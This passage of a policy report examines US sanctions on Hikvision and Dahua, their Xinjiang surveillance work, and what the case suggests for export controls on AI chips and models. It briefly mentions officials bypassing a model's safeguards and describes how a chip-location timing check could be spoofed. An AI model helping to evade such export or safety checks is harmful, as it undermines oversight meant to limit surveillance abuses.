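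Even for smaller firms, the estimate may include effects of measures other than the Entity List. The US government sometimes also imposes restrictions such as an investment or purchasing ban on the same company, and the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

Studies disagree about how the sanctions affected innovation. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank working paper, used patent records for about 28,000 Chinese firms, 182 of them listed. It found that listed firms later filed fewer patents, and that other inventors cited those patents less. Firms that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. Firms that already had many patents lost less. Hikvision, which spent 11.8 billion yuan on research and development in 2025 and had nearly 27,000 technical staff, is probably closer to that group.

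Albertson and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 and 2025 that instead find more research spending, more patenting or better innovation performance after listing. The findings may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A firm that has to replace an American chip will spend more on research, but the result may only be a substitute for something it could once buy. The World Bank data also end in 2021, which leaves little time for new research to produce patents after the 2019 listings. Albertson and colleagues also cite a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, which finds that Chinese companies replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese and other foreign ones. The American suppliers lost profits and jobs.

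### Conduct in Xinjiang

The clearest change in the companies' conduct came in December 2024, when Hikvision and Dahua each ended five contracts in Xinjiang. IPVM had reported that Hikvision agreed to build and operate police projects there for 11 to 21 years. A contract of that length signed in 2017 would have run until at least 2028, so Hikvision seems to have left early.

Sanctions are a plausible reason. The 2023 listings tied Hikvision's legal trouble directly to its Xinjiang subsidiaries, and both companies had come to depend more on foreign customers, some of whom object to such work. Hikvision's own reviewer, Pierre-Richard Prosper, had also raised the objection, telling the company's partners in a speech obtained by IPVM that "the Western world would not accept the targeting of one group".

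But the exits came more than five years after the original listing, and financial reasons could also explain them. Long contracts with local governments tie up capital and expose a company to late payment. By 2025 Hikvision was telling shareholders that it had shifted its focus from growth to the quality of its operations, and it was working harder to collect what customers owed. Dahua gave no reason for ending its contracts. The sanctions may have contributed, perhaps by making projects with poor returns even less attractive, but there is no good basis for calling them the main cause.

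Ending a contract to run a system does not remove the cameras or stop a distributor from selling new ones. The Yanqi school ordered its Hikvision devices only two months before the exits.

The evidence on Uyghur analytics also conflicts. In July 2022 Hikvision said that it had stopped equipping cameras to identify ethnic minorities. But the Chengmai contract, awarded five months later, described Uyghur detection as part of a product's "Standard Configuration". IPVM's Charles Rollet told The China Project that this raised doubts about whether Hikvision had ever phased the function out. Officials may have copied an old product description into the contract, so its wording is weaker evidence than a test of the delivered equipment would be. Hikvision did not reply to IPVM's questions.

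### The state's capacity for surveillance

Even if Dahua and Hikvision had stopped all their work in Xinjiang, the police could have turned to other suppliers. IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* found that Uniview, another large camera maker from Hangzhou, had hundreds of projects across China, including in Xinjiang and Tibet, and had provided the government with Uyghur tracking software. The United States had not yet sanctioned Uniview. BIS added it to the Entity List in December 2024, five years after its two larger rivals.

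*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) uses government and corporate records to examine how the authorities buy surveillance equipment in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaus are the main buyers, and are acquiring biometric systems that use AI. They buy largely through Chinese distributors, especially the three biggest telecoms companies. Hikvision and Uniview are still major manufacturers of the equipment, despite sanctions on both.

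Listing a manufacturer does not stop it from selling its products within China, as in Yanqi. Kondi concludes that sanctions on named manufacturers reach less and less of this trade as China's own industry grows, and calls for measures aimed at distributors and end users as well. Foreign companies remain part of the supply chain, so restrictions on components could still have some effect.

Purchasing records cannot show what the police would have bought if the United States had done nothing, and their systems might have been cheaper or more capable. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents among Chinese firms whose technologies are used in the fields of listed companies. The restrictions may therefore have encouraged some of the domestic supply that now weakens them. But China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2019, and the much broader controls on Huawei and advanced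 semiconductors gave it stronger reasons to continue.

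## Lessons drawn for governing frontier AI

Human rights groups cite Dahua and Hikvision when they call for controls on chips, cloud services and AI models. Most writers on frontier AI base their arguments on chips and language models instead, so applying their conclusions to the two camera makers, or applying lessons from the camera makers to frontier AI, is an inference. The comparison is weakest on computing power, because recognising a face takes far less of it than training a frontier model.

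### Controlling the user or the capability

*China's Technogenocide*, a student report by Cota, Elkins and colleagues for the advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs (April 2026), uses Hikvision and Dahua to show the weakness of blacklisting companies by name. It argues that a company has to be large and organised to threaten US national security, whereas small and obscure firms can take part in repression. China registered 32.73 million new businesses in 2023. The Entity List therefore covers the famous camera makers but misses many subcontractors, data processors and software suppliers. The report calls for making mass surveillance a legal ground for export controls in its own right, with restrictions on technologies such as face recognition, gait analysis and predictive policing.

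In 2020, exporters responded to a similar idea by telling BIS that face recognition was too common to control. A ban on exporting American surveillance software also would not stop Chinese companies from writing their own. BIS added the speech and language company iFlytek to its Entity List on the same day as Dahua and Hikvision, yet *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) singles it out as a major supplier of language-model systems to China's police, courts and prisons.

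Performance thresholds avoid the need to name every buyer, but they miss harmful uses that need little compute. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) made this objection to a since-revoked US rule that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They wrote that almost no model had reached that level, while armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and targeting. They would rather control data, and suggest removing personal information from the training data of general-purpose models. Their main examples are military, but the gaming cards in the Yanqi school contract also fit their argument well.

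Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds were never meant to cover a school. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that compute is practical to regulate because large training runs need physical sites and a lot of electricity, governments can restrict access to the chips, and operations can be counted. Ansari adds that regulators still depend on developers' own figures and have no independent technical means of checking them.

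Some rough arithmetic shows how far apart the two problems are. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A widely used type of face recognition network needs roughly 24 billion operations to convert one face into a string of numbers. At its full theoretical speed of 176.5 trillion operations per second, one RTX 4060 Ti, a card named in the Yanqi contract, would manage:

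- 176.5 trillion ÷ 24 billion, or about 7,350 faces a second
- 10^25 operations in about 57 billion seconds, or 1,800 years

Real speeds are lower in both cases, and the card has too little memory to train a frontier model. But a limit that seriously delays a frontier developer can still leave a police force with all the face recognition it needs.

### Large models in the two companies' products

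That gap is narrowing, because both companies now sell products that use larger models. Dahua's *Constant Evolution for the Intelligent AIoT Future* (2025) introduced its Xinghan range, which combines vision, language and multimodal models (which handle text, images and other data together). An operator can search recorded video by describing a person or vehicle in ordinary words, or create an alarm by typing what should trigger it. Dahua names "digital public security" among the intended markets.

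Hikvision launched hundreds of large-model products in 2025, according to its annual report. Some have nothing to do with policing, such as an audio model that Hikvision says increased the detection rate of defective components in factory inspections by 70 percent. But Chinese police are also buying its newer cameras. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, describes a police tender in Datong for Hikvision cameras that identify gender, posture and clothing. With the latest generation, officers can type a description, such as a woman wearing a red hat, and get the matching clips.

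Alarms that operators set by typing a description could make Uyghur analytics harder to detect. IPVM found the earlier versions because the companies had described ethnicity detection as a product feature, which they wouldn't need to do if operators could write any rule themselves. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, gives the example of a user asking for an alert whenever a Black man enters the neighbourhood, and warns that such models are unreliable. There is no public evidence that police have used Dahua's Xinghan or Hikvision's Guanlan models to pick out Uyghurs in this way, and a manufacturer could block such requests.

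It is less clear how much chip controls can slow these products. The Decoder cites a policy paper in which Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, warned that China could greatly expand AI surveillance by 2028 if it keeps closing the gap in compute. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain from controls on them, but the warning is plausible for systems that analyse millions of video streams with large models. According to The New York Times' *China's security state sells an AI dream*, presenters at a Chinese police technology conference that Hikvision attended acknowledged that US restrictions had made their plans harder to carry out, but promised to use Chinese alternatives.

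Much of the equipment, however, runs smaller models on site. Security Today's *China is building the world’s largest AI-powered surveillance system* describes devices that process video on their own chips while recording. Other police agencies are keeping their old cameras and replacing the servers behind them with AI-capable PCs, which also cuts their cloud costs. Compute is also not always the main obstacle. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for effective monitoring, because companies have little reason to improve their models for such small markets. The Chinese state is therefore paying for specialised models.

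### Chokepoints and substitutes

Restrictions on supply work best when the buyer has no other supplier. Police in Xinjiang could buy cameras from Uniview, and camera makers could replace many of their American parts. Advanced AI chips have far fewer suppliers. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) argues that export controls have worked where they targeted "real chokepoints" such as the Dutch machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States.

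CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have mainly sped up China's shift to domestic suppliers. Beijing had subsidised domestic chips for years, but customers preferred better foreign ones. The risk of losing access to foreign chips gave customers their own reason to switch. Chinese firms' share of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment rose from 25 to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025, and CSIS quotes a forecast that domestic firms will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

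Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable US controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began before the chip restrictions. These examples show that substitution can happen without controls, but they don't rule out that controls accelerate it. The two sets of figures are also compatible. If Chinese companies buy 100 domestic and 300 foreign chips one year and 150 of each the next, the domestic share doubles to 50 percent while the total supply falls by a quarter. Beijing has also caused part of the shift by discouraging companies from buying the H200s that Washington now allows.

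Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that export controls can also increase the Chinese state's influence over companies. One Beijing development zone refunds 40 percent of a company's computing bill if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it does not, a difference of 1 million yuan on a bill of 10 million. When foreign chips become scarce, more companies depend on this subsidised computing and have more reason to follow the state's priorities. Sun accepts that the effect would break down if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models, but thinks this has not happened yet. Feith's evidence of shortages suggests that it may be closer than Sun believes.

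Feith, CSIS and Sun base these arguments on chips and AI companies, not on cameras. The Dahua and Hikvision cases are consistent with the chokepoint argument, since both companies could find substitutes for ordinary parts. But the cases provide little evidence about whether China can replace the most advanced chips.

AI models are a weaker chokepoint than chips because users can download capable Chinese ones. In June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by disabling both, according to CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow (2026) in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest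 AI models over security risks*. About two weeks later, Anthropic received limited permission to release Mythos 5, according to Kitson (2026) in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*. In the newspaper column *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, Lo (2026) argued that cutting off foreigners would advertise China's open models to the rest of the world. That is a reasonable prediction, but two weeks is too short to test it.

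### Checks after the sale

American companies sold billions of dollars of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies despite repeated warnings, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025). Brookings (2020) had already published a proposal to make sellers more responsible. It recommended that BIS and the State Department report publicly on surveillance companies' supply chains so that exporters would know more about their customers.

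C4ADS now recommends mandatory post-shipment checks on dual-use goods sent to regions with documented atrocity crimes, and clearer liability for exporters whose hardware reaches military or intelligence users. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* also recommends that chip producers verify buyers, after finding that regional resellers with no established Nvidia licence often handled sales to Chinese universities. Cota and colleagues go further and propose copying the rules for arms exports, under which a seller's duties continue after the sale. They also support building location tracking or usage monitoring into advanced chips.

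Such checks can establish where a chip is more easily than what someone is doing with it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate ten methods that could be in place within about a year. Four of them show the pattern:

| Question | Check | Rated effectiveness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Time its replies to a server at a known location | High | Works only after installation |
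| Who is buying it? | Screen the buyer's owners and directors | Medium | Does not monitor the buyer after the sale |
| How much compute does a cloud customer use? | Audit the provider's records | Medium | Shows the amount, not necessarily the purpose |
| What is it for? | Compare the declared use with the buyer's business | Low | A front company can give a plausible answer |

The location check uses a secret key in each advanced chip to prove that a reply to the server comes from that chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An evader can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, or use faster connections to make it seem closer. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software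 would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small compared with chipmakers' profits.

Physical inspections also rate highly, but American inspectors would need China's consent to visit a site in Xinjiang. Even a perfect location check on the Yanqi contract would have shown the seller only that a school had bought ten desktop computers and kept them on its premises. Comparing the purchase with the buyer's business would not have raised suspicion either, because desktops are a normal purchase for a school.

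Cloud providers are better placed because they deal with the customer for as long as the service runs. Ansari cites software that identified AI training in cloud data with 95 percent accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Recognising a training run would not show whether the model was for shopping or policing. Cota and colleagues report that Amazon's cloud business works with Dahua and Hikvision on surveillance products outside China, and that Microsoft's works with Hikvision. They also criticise both providers for leaving export compliance to customers. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access closes part of the gap they described, but it depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much compute is involved. A provider could therefore host a large archive of police video without coming near the compute limit.

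### What AI developers restrict themselves

An exported camera can work for years without its maker. A hosted AI model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Model weights are harder to contain than cameras or hosted models, because anyone who has the file can copy it and nobody can recall the copies. Keeping the weights private does not fully solve the problem, since Feith describes how Chinese developers use distillation, collecting a model's answers in bulk and training a rival model on them.

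Some developers restrict customers by ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) tightened the company's rules because Chinese companies were using subsidiaries elsewhere to reach its models. RTÉ reported that the ban covers companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. The ban resembles the suspended Affiliates Rule but applies to Chinese-owned firms in general, not just those on a US list. It would cover a foreign subsidiary wholly owned by Hikvision, whatever the subsidiary's conduct. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either, although some people there reach American chatbots through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

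Other rules restrict how AI is used. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy prohibited inferring people's race or religion from biometric data, and OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibited building face recognition databases without consent. Unlike an ownership ban, such rules can apply to a police force in any country, but they are harder to enforce. Cota and colleagues report that organisations linked to the Chinese Communist Party have tried to use ChatGPT to help design tools for monitoring Uyghurs. The researchers want developers to verify accounts more strictly, block such requests automatically and publish the attempts they detect. These measures could catch a user who mentions Uyghurs, but they might miss a request for help with searching video by clothing, which could as easily come from a shop.

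### Whether harsher penalties are worth the cost

In 2022 the US government considered imposing blocking sanctions on Hikvision under the Global Magnitsky Act, a law aimed at human rights abusers. The Treasury would have put the company on its Specially Designated Nationals List. At their most severe, such sanctions freeze a company's assets, and anyone in the world can be penalized for dealing with it in a transaction that has a US connection, such as a payment in dollars.

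Bateman (2022), in *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions*, opposed sanctioning Hikvision while accepting that it arguably had the worst human rights record of any globally recognisable Chinese technology company. Bateman thought sanctions could cripple Hikvision but were unlikely to change Beijing's policy in Xinjiang. Bateman also expected them to invite retaliation and create pressure to treat Dahua, iFlytek, SenseTime and Megvii the same way. Companies unsure where Washington would stop might cut their ties with the United States early. Bateman preferred export controls on products such as business software and "smart" heavy equipment, which often need customisation and continuing support from the seller. Hosted AI models share that feature, though Bateman was writing about cameras, not frontier AI.

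The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Hikvision and Dahua Facilitating Genocidal Crimes in East Turkistan* (2023) bases its case on the companies' responsibility, so the case does not depend on Beijing changing course. It calls the companies "moral pariahs" with no place in international markets, and asks governments to ban component exports to them, public purchases of their equipment and investment in them. The group had already welcomed a bill in Congress for Magnitsky sanctions on both companies. Such blocking sanctions could also threaten the companies' foreign sales, which the Entity List does not restrict.

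Later events partly support both sides. Feith says Washington shelved the Affiliates Rule after Beijing threatened retaliation, so Bateman's fear was realistic even for a much milder measure. But both companies ended Xinjiang contracts in 2024, perhaps partly to protect their foreign sales. Threatening those sales would do less to stop Chinese police from buying the companies' cameras, because domestic purchases don't require dollars or foreign banks.

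The same dispute has begun over frontier AI. Joe Khawam has proposed gradually tougher sanctions on Chinese developers that distil American models. Sun agrees that prosecutions and sanctions can deter particular acts, but argues that the subsidies rewarding companies for acquiring AI capabilities would remain. Sanctions could cut a developer off from its foreign customers and banks, as they could a camera maker, but they could not remove a model that people had already downloaded.
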